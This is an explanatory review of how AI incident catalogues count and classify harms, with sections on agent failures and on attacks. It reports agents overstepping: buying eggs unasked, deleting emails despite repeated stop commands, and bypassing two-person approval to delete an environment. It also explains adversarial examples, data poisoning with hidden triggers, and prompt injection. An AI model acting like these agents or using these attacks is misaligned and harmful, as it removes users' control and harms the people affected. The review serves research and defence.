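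In another 48 incidents, somebody apparently meant to do harm, but Hoffmann couldn't determine whether they had misused an ordinary system or used one built to cause it. This difficulty is common with deepfakes, because a fake video can circulate widely without anyone knowing which tool produced it. The gap is serious because the remedies differ. The developer of a general image generator can add safeguards against misuse. If the developer wants the app to produce abusive images, safeguards are no help, but legislators can ban the app.

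Hoffmann also concludes that the risk of harm "correlates only weakly" with how capable a model is. That claim is somewhat too strong, because the study doesn't measure the capability of the systems in its sample. It does include a good number of cases, like the one in Arkansas, in which a simple, single-purpose program did serious damage. These cases show that rules aimed only at the most powerful models would miss a lot of harm, but they can't show how much more or less dangerous a powerful model is without data on how many systems of each kind were in use.

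### What the MIT tracker shows

According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, the MIT tracker covers about 1,600 incidents, many more than a human annotator could manage. Malicious actors are currently the largest domain, followed by system failures.

Two earlier snapshots give exact shares. The AI Incident Database hosts MIT labels for 988 incidents, of which 283 (29%) fall under malicious actors and misuse, 261 (26%) under system failures, and 219 (22%) under discrimination and toxicity. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Risk Classification Overview* is a larger version that covers roughly 1,200 incidents, judging by its percentages. By then, malicious actors accounted for 35% of incidents and system failures for 22%. Among incidents from 2025, malicious actors accounted for 57%.

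In the "malicious actors" domain, 329 of the 426 incidents were cases of fraud, scams or targeted manipulation, and MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* classifies very few recent ones as cyberattacks. The fraud category also includes humiliating or sexual images of real people. In its roundup for November 2025 to January 2026, the AI Incident Database linked seven new records of sexual imagery to schools and minors.

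The "Discrimination and toxicity" domain also covers different kinds of incident. Of its 219 incidents, 115 concern unfair discrimination or misrepresentation. The rest involve either toxic content, such as hate speech or dangerous advice, or systems that work less well for some groups. For biased predictions, the subdomain counts are a better guide than the 22% figure for the whole domain, which is too high.

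The MIT AI Risk Initiative found that the share of incidents involving fraud, scams and manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025, while the share due to a lack of capability or robustness fell. Systems that generate video, voices or images now account for around half of all reported incidents, and the most common purpose overall is making deepfake videos. TIME reported in January 2026 that incidents of AI-generated misinformation and discrimination had decreased in 2025, while incidents in the human-computer interaction domain, including cases of what the press calls "ChatGPT psychosis", had risen.

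The shares add up to 100%, so a surge in deepfakes lowers the share of every other kind of incident, even if self-driving cars crash as often as before. Journalists also grow tired of familiar stories and may report fewer of them. A falling share therefore doesn't show that AI systems have become more robust.

The tracker also estimates how the European Union's AI Act would treat the systems involved. It currently labels 5% of incidents as involving uses that the Act would prohibit and 26% as involving uses that it would treat as high-risk. If these labels are roughly right, more than two thirds of the recorded incidents involve uses in the Act's less strictly regulated classes. However, language models had the most difficulty assigning this label in MIT's own tests.

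### Why the two counts of intent differ

Part of the explanation is how each project handles thin evidence. Hoffmann assumes that harm was unintentional unless there is evidence otherwise, because outsiders rarely know what a company discussed before it released a product. Harm caused by a firm that ignored an obvious danger may therefore be classified as unintentional. Hoffmann acknowledges that intent is a spectrum, with negligence and recklessness in the middle, and suggests that later studies divide it more finely.

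MIT also defines intent differently, counting an outcome as intentional if somebody expected it while pursuing a goal, whether or not they wanted to hurt anyone. Hoffmann treats the hardship caused by the Starbucks software as unintentional, since the company probably wasn't trying to make its workers' lives difficult. But a manager who tells a program to cut labour costs by adjusting shifts can expect shifts to change a lot, so the same incident could count as intentional under MIT's definition.

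The counts also depend on how many categories an incident can receive. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), the model must pick a single category in each taxonomy, whereas Hoffmann can assign several mechanisms to one incident. If a fraudster uses a chatbot whose safeguards malfunction, Hoffmann might record both misuse and AI failure, but the tracker's model must classify the incident as either intentional or unintentional.

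The gap is also smaller than the headlines suggest. In the 988-incident snapshot, 57% of incidents were unintentional and 42% intentional, which agrees with Hoffmann's "most". The intentional share was 51% in the later version, which has roughly 1,200 incidents. A random sample of 200 can easily be off by seven percentage points, so Hoffmann's and MIT's results could both come from much the same set of incidents. Within MIT's labels, the intentional share rose every year from 2021 to 2025, and this trend is probably more informative than the difference between the two projects.

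### Generative AI and the people it harms

Generative AI, which produces new text, images, audio or video, explains much of that rise. For *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025), Li, Bickersteth and colleagues collected 499 incidents involving it from the AIID and AIAAIC. They left out the OECD's monitor because software selects its cases and its definition is broader. Two of the researchers trained together on a tenth of the incidents, then coded the rest separately and met regularly to settle disagreements. They could assign each incident up to two harms and any number of "failure modes", the paper's term for the technical or human problems behind a harm.

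Of the 499 incidents, 301 involved problems with how people used the systems. Malicious use was by far the most common, with 198. In another 80, somebody used AI where others expected human work, as when a publisher replaced an illustrator with an image generator or a student submitted a chatbot's essay. Problems with how developers collected and used data, such as scraping personal information or copyrighted art from the web, came up in 86 incidents. Hallucination, in which a model presents something false as fact, came up in 56. Only 19 involved adversarial prompting, in which a system misbehaves because someone wrote input to make it do so.

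Most of the incidents harmed people who weren't using the system at all, such as the subject of a deepfake or a company that received a call from a fake executive. By contrast, a 2024 study by Velázquez and colleagues, which Li, Bickersteth and colleagues discuss, found that across 639 AI incidents of all kinds, the person harmed was usually the one using the system. Velázquez and colleagues used language models to classify the incidents, which may explain some of the difference, but a deepfake does generally harm someone other than its maker. Warnings and terms of service addressed to users would therefore do little for most victims of generative AI.

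Allowing several failure modes also helps classify the invented legal precedents, which were hard to place earlier. In the court cases, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues recorded both hallucination by the model and improper use by the lawyer who failed to check its work. The harm required both, so recording both seems better than making annotators decide whether Sullivan & Cromwell's filing was the model's mistake or a lawyer's.

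When the sources didn't establish whether anyone was harmed, the researchers assumed the worst case, which probably makes the incidents look worse than they were. For example, a chatbot persuaded a user to have a dog put down, and they coded the incident as though the decision had been wrong, although the dog may have been dying. This assumption affects the harm categories more than the failure modes, so the high figure for malicious use doesn't depend on it.

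A 2024 Google DeepMind study of generative-AI misuse is now mainly of historical interest. It covered only misuse, so it couldn't show how common misuse is compared with hallucination or careless use.

### When a system does more than it was asked

A journalist who wanted a list of options asked Operator, an AI agent from OpenAI, to find cheap eggs nearby. Operator instead bought a dozen for about $31 and charged them to his card.

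Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, studied 695 failures in interactions between people and agents. They began with all 3,754 records in the AIID and AIAAIC databases on 17 June 2026 and searched them for the names of 98 agent products, for the tag "agentic", and for the words "agent" and "bot" in titles. After removing duplicates, they had 950 candidates. They checked each against its sources and discarded 255, for example because no real agent was involved or nothing had gone wrong. To see what the search had missed, they read 280 of the remaining records and found 23 that belonged in the study. At that rate, the search would have missed around 230 relevant records in total.

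The title may mislead readers about the sample, because Wang and colleagues define "agent" loosely enough to include ChatGPT and Amazon's Alexa. In 453 of the 695 incidents, the system had low autonomy, meaning a person took part at every step. In the other 242, it had high autonomy, meaning it made and acted on decisions itself between occasional checks. Wang and colleagues sorted the failures into 12 modes, and one incident could have several.

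| What went wrong | All | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent went beyond what the user had asked or understood | 261 | 170 | 91 |
| User couldn't tell where information came from | 224 | 184 | 40 |
| Nobody noticed an error before it had effects | 152 | 114 | 38 |
| User didn't know it was an AI, or what role it had | 88 | 63 | 25 |
| User couldn't easily pause, redirect or limit the agent | 81 | 45 | 36 |
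| User saw the problem but had no time to stop it | 60 | 6 | 54 |
| Behaviour drifted over repeated use | 56 | 43 | 13 |
| User became emotionally or mentally dependent | 54 | 49 | 5 |
| Old permissions spread to new activities | 44 | 16 | 28 |
| An attempt to stop the agent or hand over to a human failed | 42 | 25 | 17 |
| Nobody could undo or put right the damage | 42 | 22 | 20 |
| User couldn't see what the agent was doing | 38 | 19 | 19 |

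Agents went too far in about 38% of incidents at both levels of autonomy. The biggest difference was in users' chance to step in. Users saw a problem but had no time to stop it in 22% of the high-autonomy incidents and 1% of the low-autonomy ones. One coding agent deleted a company's live database and every backup stored with it in about nine seconds. Wang and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions from such differences, since the counts reflect what the public heard about, but a gap this large is unlikely to come from reporting alone. The gap also makes sense because a person who reads each answer before acting on it has a chance to stop.

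The consequences also differ in kind. At low autonomy, an image tool asked to make an Asian student's photograph look more professional lightened her skin and gave her blue eyes, but she could discard the picture. At high autonomy, an agent called OpenClaw began deleting a user's emails in bulk and continued despite her repeated commands to stop. She had to get to her computer to shut it down, and by then it had permanently deleted more than 200 emails.

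In December 2025 an engineer at Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services, assigned an agent called Kiro to fix a bug. Changes to live systems normally needed approval from two people, but Kiro had inherited the engineer's elevated permissions and could bypass the rule. It deleted the environment it was working on in order to rebuild it, which took a service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. A more capable model might have chosen a less disruptive fix, but narrower permissions would have prevented the outage whichever fix the model chose.

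Wang and colleagues conclude that failures depend more on how people set up an agent than on how competent the model is. The Kiro case supports this, but their method can't prove it in general, because they read reports of past incidents and never compared one model under two different set-ups. News reports also tend to describe what an agent had access to more clearly than why the model made a choice, which would favour their explanation.

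Failures like Kiro's are still a small part of the public record. The AI Incident Database grouped its 109 new records from February to April 2026 by type, with seven under agents and workflow software and another seven under vehicles, robots and clinical devices.

### Failures that never make the news

Many AI products consist of several programs working together. A *retriever* finds documents relevant to a question, a language model writes an answer from them, other tools look things up or carry out actions, and an *orchestrator* decides what runs when. *Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) collects 150 incidents in such systems, 97 from the public records of 12 open-source projects and 53 from companies that wished to remain anonymous. To be included, an incident had to have a documented cause and to have affected users or been serious enough to alert the engineer on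 duty.

At one company, a scheduled job rebuilt the index that the retriever searched, using a new method of turning documents into numbers. The system still used the old method for users' questions, so the two sets of numbers no longer matched. The retriever kept returning documents, most of them now irrelevant, and the language model kept writing fluent answers from them. Every component was running normally, and nobody investigated until nine days later, after a user had complained.

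Paul and Nandy found 23 failure modes and grouped them by where the trouble started. Retrieval accounted for 38 incidents, generating answers for 31, tools for 29, orchestration for 28, and data passed between components in the wrong form for 24. In 51% of the incidents, the system kept producing output that passed its automatic health checks but was wrong. Engineers took 4.2 days on average to detect such failures, compared with 12 minutes for a crash.

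They also deliberately introduced faults into a test system with six components. Checks on the quality of what one component passed to the next caught 73% of the silent failures. That result comes from a single test system, and a real product may have many more components.

These incidents are different from the AIID's. Some did no harm beyond waking an engineer, and hardly any would interest a newspaper. The company reports came from a few organisations, and outsiders can't check them. At least one example looks wrong as described. Paul and Nandy attribute a failure to the number 0.85 turning into 0.85000000000000001 when passed between two programming languages, but both languages normally store those two numbers identically. The broad finding about silent failures is more believable, since a health check that only tests whether a program is running can't detect a bad answer.

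If silent failures are as common elsewhere, news-based catalogues must miss a great many of them.

### Are three patterns enough?

Attacks, noise and bias can all make a model produce a wrong output, but they explain only a minority of the incidents involving generative AI.

Of the 14 failure modes that Li, Bickersteth and colleagues use, adversarial prompting (19 incidents) matches attack, and poor-quality training data (25) comes closest to bias. None corresponds to noise. Even if all 56 hallucinations counted as failures to generalise, the total would be at most 100 of the 499 incidents, about half the number that involved malicious use. The patterns are a better fit for Hoffmann's sample, which includes older systems such as face recognition and driver assistance. Noise and bias would both fall under AI failure, so together they could account for up to 89 of the 200 incidents, though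 the real number must be lower because that category also includes ordinary programming errors like the one in Arkansas.

Some harms only partly fit the patterns of attacks, noise and bias. Failed oversight usually begins with a wrong output, and the visa scandal wouldn't have happened if the voice software had been accurate. But improving only the software would leave in place a review process that had accepted an absurd result for three years. Some misuse is also a security failure, as McGregor argues, but most deepfake makers don't have to bypass safeguards because they can use an app that has none.

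Agents that exceed their instructions are harder to classify. When an agent is asked for the price of eggs and buys them, the cause may well be poor generalisation, since the model has misjudged an unfamiliar situation. But the agent was also able to spend money without asking, because of a decision people made when they designed the product.

Systems that work but are used in unsuitable settings don't fit the categories of attack, noise or bias. If Starbucks' software had predicted customer traffic more accurately, it might have changed workers' shifts even more often. Technical robustness or fairness would not have given them a predictable income either.

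The three patterns are still useful for deciding what to demand of a model, which is roughly how Wing used them. Hoffmann's six mechanisms are a better starting point for classifying incidents because they also cover what users, supervisors and employers do. Their weakness is that the "AI failure" category groups a car blinded by glare with a biased risk score and a chatbot's invented court case, which need different remedies. Splitting it into noise, bias, invented facts, actions beyond the user's request and plain software errors would make it much more useful to engineers. Hoffmann doesn't divide the 89 failures this way, so the study has no separate figure for noise or bias.

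## How far can the counts be trusted?

The AIID's total for 2025 was 55% higher than its total for 2024. That alone doesn't show that AI systems became more dangerous, because the number of records depends on three things at once:

records = uses × harms per use × share of harms recorded

The catalogues supply only the left-hand side. A failure rate needs the number of uses as its denominator, and companies seldom publish that. Nobody knows the share of harms that reach a catalogue either, and it changes as journalists and volunteers pay more or less attention. These invented figures for a chatbot show what can happen:

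| Year | Uses | Harms per million uses | Harms | Share recorded | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 million | 10 | 100 | 25% | 25 |
| 2 | 40 million | 5 | 200 | 25% | 50 |
| 3 | 40 million | 5 | 200 | 50% | 100 |

The number of records doubles in year 2, even though each use is half as risky as before. It doubles again in year 3 only because journalists cover more of the cases.

### When use grows faster than harm

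*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* works through the real example of conversations in which people in the US sought support from a chatbot over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. It examines how often the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them. The AIID had two matching records for 2024 and 12 for 2025.

To estimate use, the researchers started from OpenAI's statement that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning. They combined this with the company's figures on how often its models responded badly, and applied both to other chatbots. On these estimates, relevant conversations rose from about 4 million to 12 million. Bad responses rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, so total harm grew by two thirds even though the share of conversations that went wrong fell from 60% to about a third.

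The direction is more credible than the totals. OpenAI measured the percentages of bad responses in conversations it called "challenging", so applying them to every relevant conversation probably overstates the harm. The researchers also ran a simulation with rough allowances for error. Use rose and harm per use fell in 59% of the runs, both rose in 10%, and the rest were too close to call.

The example also shows that a record doesn't always correspond to one harm. Of the AIID's 12 records for 2025, six concerned individual people, three described safety tests and three were broad stories, including one about OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal thinking. The OECD's monitor had 77 matches for that year, but three cases remained after the researchers removed duplicates and general stories.

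### A check against compulsory crash reports

California counts both the failures and the uses of self-driving cars, which is rare. Companies that test the cars there must report every collision within ten days and their total mileage every year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the collision reports with the AIID's self-driving incidents from January 2019 to February 2025. The AIID never recorded more than four incidents in a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions.

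The two monthly series had a correlation of 0.123, on a scale where 1 means they rise and fall together and 0 means no linear relationship. Shifting one series by up to six months, to allow for slow reporting, never produced a statistically significant match. The researchers also used fixed rules to assign each month a phase, such as "rapid expansion", based on each series separately. The two phases matched in 15% of months, compared with about 10% expected by chance.

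The comparison is somewhat unfair to the AIID. Its incidents appear to have included Teslas under human supervision and a few crashes outside California, neither of which belongs in the state's figures. The state also counts minor collisions that no newspaper would cover. Even so, anyone using the AIID's monthly counts to follow road safety in California would have learned very little.

From December 2020 to November 2024, the AIID's count was roughly flat, while incidents per million miles drifted downwards. That is consistent with cars becoming safer while driving more miles, but the decline wasn't statistically significant. If the true rate had been constant, a trend at least that strong would have appeared by chance about 27% of the time.

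Recent counts are also incomplete, because records arrive late. The average delay for the self-driving incidents was 170 days. Allmendinger and colleagues found a median gap of 117 days between the start of a harm and the date of its record. The gap exceeded 485 days for a quarter of the incidents with both dates.

### From a failure to a record

A failure has to pass several filters before it enters a catalogue. *A pragmatic classification framework* lists six: somebody has to detect the harm, recognise AI as a cause, make a record that survives, and pass it to someone who reports it, and the report then has to reach the catalogue and fall within its scope. The losses multiply, so if each filter let through 70% of cases, only about 12% would be catalogued.

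Even the companies that run AI systems have difficulty detecting failures. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people rather than automatic monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents. The evidence may also be split among a model's developer, a cloud provider and an app maker, none of whom sees all of it. AI has no widely used equivalent of aviation's confidential system for reporting near misses.

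Whether a failure is disclosed depends on who has a reason to report it. The AIID began tagging companies' official responses to incidents, as cybersecurity databases do, but *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) found very few such responses. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* also found too little reporting by the developers and users of AI. In the agent registry that Kumar and colleagues compiled, the largest block of sources comes from one independent research site. Companies with well-developed disclosure programmes are also more visible than others, so they can look worse than companies that hide their flaws.

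Journalists favour sudden and shocking events. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that a child's growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produces a single event that anyone could report. Every case in the study came from a third party, such as a journalist or a litigant, rather than from a child's own account.

Interest in AI failures also changes over time. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), public attention to AI brings more reports to the AIID, but individual failures may attract less coverage as AI becomes routine. Daniel Atherton, the AIID editor, told TIME that the rise in incidents partly reflects greater media scrutiny. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the stories in the OECD's monitor into 14 themes and finds that some are gaining coverage relative to the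 rest.

Catalogues draw on news reports and can also influence them. Abraham and colleagues, who include the AIID's Sean McGregor, recall that an AIID blog post described deepfake fraud as "a default business model". Four days later the Guardian reported that such fraud was happening on an industrial scale, and its headline called the informal post a "study".

English-language sources dominate, and nobody knows how much this skews the results. Kumar and colleagues searched in English, and *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* covers mostly English-language reporting. Neither project labelled incidents by country, so neither can measure the skew. *A pragmatic classification framework* gives an example of the kind of failure that is probably missed. In it, a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country penalises people from certain postcodes, no victim can afford to sue, and the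 lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having named the problem.

Finally, the counts depend on how much time contributors and editors have. By spring 2026 the AIID had received 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named people. Most contributors send in articles they happen to read and don't search systematically. The two current incident editors then have to check the submissions.

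Missing cases can distort shares as well as totals. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) suggests using bounds devised by the economist Charles Manski, which allow for the most extreme possibilities among unreported cases. The same reasoning applies to MIT's finding that malicious actors accounted for 57% of incidents from 2025. If the AIID missed half of all incidents, the true share could be anywhere from 28.5%, if none of the missing ones involved malicious actors, to 78.5%, if all of them did. If it missed nine in ten, the range would be about 6% to 96%. The extremes are unlikely, but only evidence about the missing cases could narrow the range.

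### What companies tell their investors

Companies know about failures that no journalist has heard of. American securities law requires listed companies to tell investors about material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important, so their filings might have served as a check on press reports. *The AI incident disclosure shadow* (Chincholikar and Chawla, 2026) examines whether companies' filings mention incidents that are already public.

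The researchers began with 1,389 AIID incidents dated 2019 to 2026 and matched 307 of them to 21 US-listed companies. Most of the rest involved private firms, individuals, generic groups, or organisations they couldn't identify with confidence. For each match, they searched the company's annual, quarterly and special reports from the following 12 months.

| Strongest mention in the company's filings | Incidents | Share |
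|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| Only a legal consequence, such as an investigation | 3 | 1.0% |
| General language about the same kind of technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

One of the four was the failure of Zillow's algorithm-driven business of buying and selling homes, which cost about $304 million to wind down. Two involved Cruise, the self-driving unit of General Motors, and the fourth was the subject of a lawsuit against Meta. Large losses and legal proceedings seem to bring incidents into the filings, but four cases are too few to prove this. The sample also included 70 incidents of misinformation or harmful content and 57 errors by generative AI, none of which the companies specifically mentioned.

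The general language covered both the technology and the type of harm involved in only 84 of the 278 cases.

The low figure is well supported. Chincholikar and Chawla read all the relevant filings for 40 incidents in the bottom two rows and found that their search had missed no mentions. The counts in the middle rows are less certain, because a second reader classified all three "legal consequence" cases differently. On review, the researchers moved one of these cases up a row, which would make five specific mentions instead of four.

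None of this shows that the companies broke the law. Many incidents are too small to matter to an investor in Alphabet or Meta, which together account for more than half of the sample, and no general US rule required companies to report AI incidents. The study also left out press releases and earnings calls. Because it started with incidents the press had already found, it can't show how many the press missed.

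Allmendinger and colleagues similarly found, in a larger sample from three catalogues, that companies themselves reported 33 of 1,901 incidents (1.7%). They also identified 972 cases in which a company first warned investors about a type of AI risk. Only 6% of these warnings came within a year after an incident of that type at the same company. Of all 972, 94% came in 2023 or later, after ChatGPT had made AI a public concern. Filings therefore seem to follow public attention much as the catalogues do, which makes them a poor independent check on the counts.

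### Estimating what both catalogues missed

The overlap between two incident catalogues can be used to estimate the total number of incidents, including those missing from both. The method is called capture-recapture, and ecologists use it to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch some, mark them and put them back. If a fifth of a later catch has marks, the original catch was probably about a fifth of the population. Epidemiologists use overlapping lists of patients in place of the two catches.

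Wang and colleagues reported a suitable overlap, though they used it only to justify searching both catalogues. AIAAIC had 20 incidents with "agent" in the title and the AIID had 16, with six incidents in both. The AIID thus had six of AIAAIC's 20, or 30%. If it catches 30% of all such incidents, its 16 records imply a total of about 53:

20 × 16 / 6 ≈ 53

Together the catalogues had 30 different incidents, so about 23 would be missing from both.

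The formula assumes that an incident in one catalogue is no more likely than any other to be in the second. That is probably false here, because both catalogues rely on the news. Well-known incidents tend to appear in both and obscure ones in neither, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. For example, if independent catalogues would have shared only four incidents, the estimated total would be 80. The method also can't account for incidents that nobody reported, because they had no chance of entering either catalogue.

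Searching by title could instead make the estimate too high, because the search misses a match if one catalogue's title says "agent" and the other's says "coding tool". The numbers are so small that one match more or less changes the estimate a lot. Five matches would give a total of 64, and seven would give 46. A standard correction for small samples lowers the estimate from 53 to 50, with a rough 95% range from the 30 incidents already seen to 72.

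Wang and colleagues' broader search for agent products shows how unstable the method can be. It produced 979 records, with only 29 incidents in both catalogues, and the same formula would put the total above 7,000. The catalogues would then hold about one such incident in eight, compared with more than half in the smaller example. The researchers looked for duplicates by comparing titles and descriptions, and any match they missed would inflate the estimated total. Neither result is a usable estimate of how many agent failures there have been.

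### Do experts and models agree on the labels?

Trends in the catalogues also depend on who assigns the labels. For a pilot study published in June 2026, the MIT AI Risk Initiative asked two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research to classify ten AIID incidents separately, using only the reports in the database. The reviewers then discussed their differences and agreed on a set of labels. Eight language models classified the same incidents, and the team compared the models' labels with the agreed ones.

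Simple percentages of agreement treat a near miss on a scale like a wild disagreement. For severity and for risk level under the EU's AI Act, which both have ordered levels, the team therefore used quadratic weighted kappa. This measure squares the distance between two ratings, so a 2 against a 3 counts as 1, while a 1 against a 4 counts as 9. It then compares the result with chance:

κ = 1 − (average squared gap observed / average squared gap expected by chance)

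Identical ratings score 1, chance-level agreement scores 0, and agreement worse than chance scores below 0. The experts scored 0.31 on severity, which means the squared differences between their ratings were 69% as large as chance would have produced. They agreed more on EU risk level, scoring 0.56. These scores are usually labelled "fair" and "moderate" respectively.

Several models matched or beat the experts' score on severity, but four of the eight models, including GPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored below zero on EU risk level. After the team added five clarifications to the instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 matched or beat the experts' agreement on every taxonomy tested. Opus 4.6 was also the most consistent, giving the same answer 94% of the time when the team repeated a question, compared with 69% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

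That doesn't establish that the best model classifies as well as an expert. The team improved the instructions and tested them on the same ten incidents, so the gains may not carry over to others. The comparison also favours the models, because it measures them against labels the experts agreed on after discussion, but measures each expert against the other's first attempt. For most of the taxonomies, a single incident changes the rate of exact agreement by ten percentage points. The team acknowledges that the sample is small and plans a larger study, with some incidents held back for testing.

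Newer models may label incidents more accurately. Allmendinger and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 a detailed codebook, and on 100 incidents it agreed with a human coder at a kappa of 0.92. They used different labels from MIT's and only one human coder, so the scores aren't directly comparable. Still, labelling errors look easier to fix than missing incidents, since no model can classify an incident that never reached the catalogue. MIT plans to relabel the whole database with an updated model and instructions, which could change its published shares even if the incidents stay the same.

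### What the records can still prove

Defenders of the catalogues can accept most of these criticisms. Atherton told TIME that news remains one of the best public sources on AI's harms, and that "without tracking failures, we can't fix them". One well-documented case is enough to prove that a failure is possible. The Kiro outage at Amazon, for example, exposed a gap in permissions that other companies could check for in their own systems without knowing how many agents had caused no trouble.

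Counts also have some use as a minimum. Once researchers have removed duplicates and doubtful cases, the true number of harms can't be lower than the number recorded. Comparisons over time can work too, if the catalogue captures the same share of harms each year. If it always records a tenth, a doubling in the records means a doubling in harms, even if nobody knows the share. But attention to AI has changed so much since 2022 that a constant share is hard to believe.

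The articles behind the records can be more informative than a count of them. Abraham and colleagues read the AIID's reports on self-driving cars and picked out Waymo's first incident in California in 2016, Cruise's expansion there in 2022 and its withdrawal after a crash in October 2023. They say these events explain two of the most important shifts in the state's collision data. This was an easy test because they already knew the industry's history. *From Incidents to Insights* uses the articles to study how companies, officials and the public respond to harm, across 962 incidents.

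The records are stronger evidence that a failure can happen than of how it happened. Paeth and colleagues consider some uncertainty about causes unavoidable, and none of the 487 records in Kumar and colleagues' registry includes information on which tools the agent could use.

Examples also can't show which failure deserves attention first. A hospital with money for one safeguard needs to know whether its software more often misreads blurred scans or works badly for one group of patients, and a famous case of each doesn't show which happens more often. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* recommends getting data from the organisations that run the systems, whose logs can show how often a system was used and how often staff caught an error before it did harm.

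## How do attacks make AI systems fail, and how common are they?

An attacker can alter a model's input (an adversarial example), corrupt the data it learns from (data poisoning), or plant text that a language model will follow as an instruction (prompt injection). Striking examples are an especially poor guide to how often attacks cause failures, because researchers can build and publish laboratory attacks whenever they like, while criminals who succeed have good reason to keep quiet.

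### How a thousand tiny changes add up

A very simple model might have 1,000 inputs, such as the brightness of 1,000 dots in a small picture, each on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Every weight is either 0.1 or −0.1. A score above zero means "stop sign", and this picture scores 0.6.

An attacker who knows the weights changes every dot by 0.01, darkening it where the weight is positive and brightening it where the weight is negative. Each change lowers the score by only 0.001, but they all push the same way:

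1,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 1.0

The score falls from 0.6 to −0.4 and the model no longer reports a stop sign, although a person would probably see no difference.

Now suppose a coin toss decides whether each dot gets brighter or darker by 0.01. Most of the effects cancel out, and the score typically shifts by

√1,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 0.03

A random disturbance would have to be about 19 times stronger than typical to push this picture below zero, so in practice it never happens. The attack and the noise change each dot by the same amount and differ only in how the direction of each change is chosen. The attacker's advantage grows with the square root of the number of inputs. It is about 32-fold here and would be 1,000-fold for a modest colour photograph, which has roughly a million inputs.

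Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy at Google gave this explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). They tried the attack on a model of this simple type that told handwritten 3s from 7s. The model got 1.6% of the ordinary images wrong, and 99% wrong after the attack shifted each pixel by a quarter of its range in the direction worst for the model. That change is much bigger than 0.01, but people could still read the digits.

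### From simple models to road signs

A deep network has many layers, so no single weight links an input to the score. An attacker can instead compute the *gradient*, which gives how much the model's error would change if each input increased slightly. The attacker then moves every input a small step in the direction that increases the error. Training uses the same kind of calculation, but adjusts the parameters instead of the input.

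Goodfellow and colleagues changed a large network's classification of a photograph by altering pixel values by 0.007, about the smallest difference an ordinary image file can store. With larger changes, equal to a quarter of the pixel range, a network for reading digits misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, and its average confidence was 97.6%. A system that refers only low-confidence cases to a person would therefore have let most of these errors through.

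Researchers still disagree about why this works. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks behave almost like the simple model above, because designers choose components that are easy to train. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that idea and found that a network's response had more bends in the direction of an attack than in a random direction, the opposite of what the argument assumes. *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) reviews another explanation, that networks rely on features that predict the right answer but that a tiny change can reverse. If that is correct, the weakness is partly a by-product of accuracy and will be harder to remove.

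An attacker doesn't always need access to the target model. An altered image that fools one model often fools others with different designs or training data, so the attacker can create the image using a substitute model.

Attacks that use physical objects are harder, because the attacker can't adjust every pixel that a camera records, and the view changes with distance, angle and light. The attacker needs a bolder pattern that works across many views. The defaced stop sign in Wing's essay was one demonstration. *What Is an AI Vulnerability, and Why Should We Care?* (Tuovinen and Halunen, University of Oulu, 2024) describes others that confused facial recognition, including printed spectacle frames and a sticker on a hat. Hoffmann mentions experiments in which flaws in Tesla's Autopilot could make a car accelerate or veer towards oncoming traffic.

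### Poisoning the training data

A spam filter that learns from its users might have seen the word "refund" in 100 messages, 90 of them spam, and so treat the word as a strong warning. If an attacker with many accounts then sends 300 harmless messages containing "refund" and marks them all as genuine, only 90 of the 400 messages with that word, or 22.5%, are spam. The attacker's next fraudulent refund offer is more likely to get through, even though the filter has no programming error and learned correctly from the bad data it was given.

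A larger model has no such tally, but it is still trained to reduce its error on every example, including the planted ones. The attacker may want to make the model worse in general, or to install a hidden trigger so that it fails only when a certain mark or phrase is present. Triggers are difficult to find because an ordinary test set doesn't contain them, and the model's measured accuracy can stay as high as before. Tuovinen and Halunen point out that poisoning can also make a system biased, so a failure that looks like unfairness may be the result of an attack.

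Some people poison data to protect themselves. Artists, for example, can use a technique called Nightshade to alter their pictures so that an image generator trained on them learns the wrong associations. Tuovinen and Halunen think an artist may be entitled to do this, whatever the courts decide about training on copyrighted work, because nobody is obliged to help a company that copies their pictures from the web.

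### Why a language model has no firm boundary between instructions and data

A well-written program sends commands and data to a database separately. If a customer types a command into the surname field, the database stores it as a surname and does not run it.

A language model has no such separation. The developer's instructions, the user's question and any documents the system has retrieved all become one sequence of word fragments, and the model computes its reply from the whole sequence. Developers add markers to show where each part begins, and they train models to prioritize the developer's instructions. But the markers are part of the same sequence, and the model has only learned to respect them, so the surrounding software can't guarantee that it will. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) gives this lack of a reliable boundary as the cause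 of prompt injection.

Sometimes the attacker is the user, who tries to bypass a chatbot's safeguards through prompts, which is called jailbreaking. Hoffmann finds that the attacks in the AIID that caused real harm were often of this kind. In *indirect* prompt injection, the attacker is someone else, who plants text in a web page, email or file. The model then processes that text during a task for an innocent user, who may never see it.

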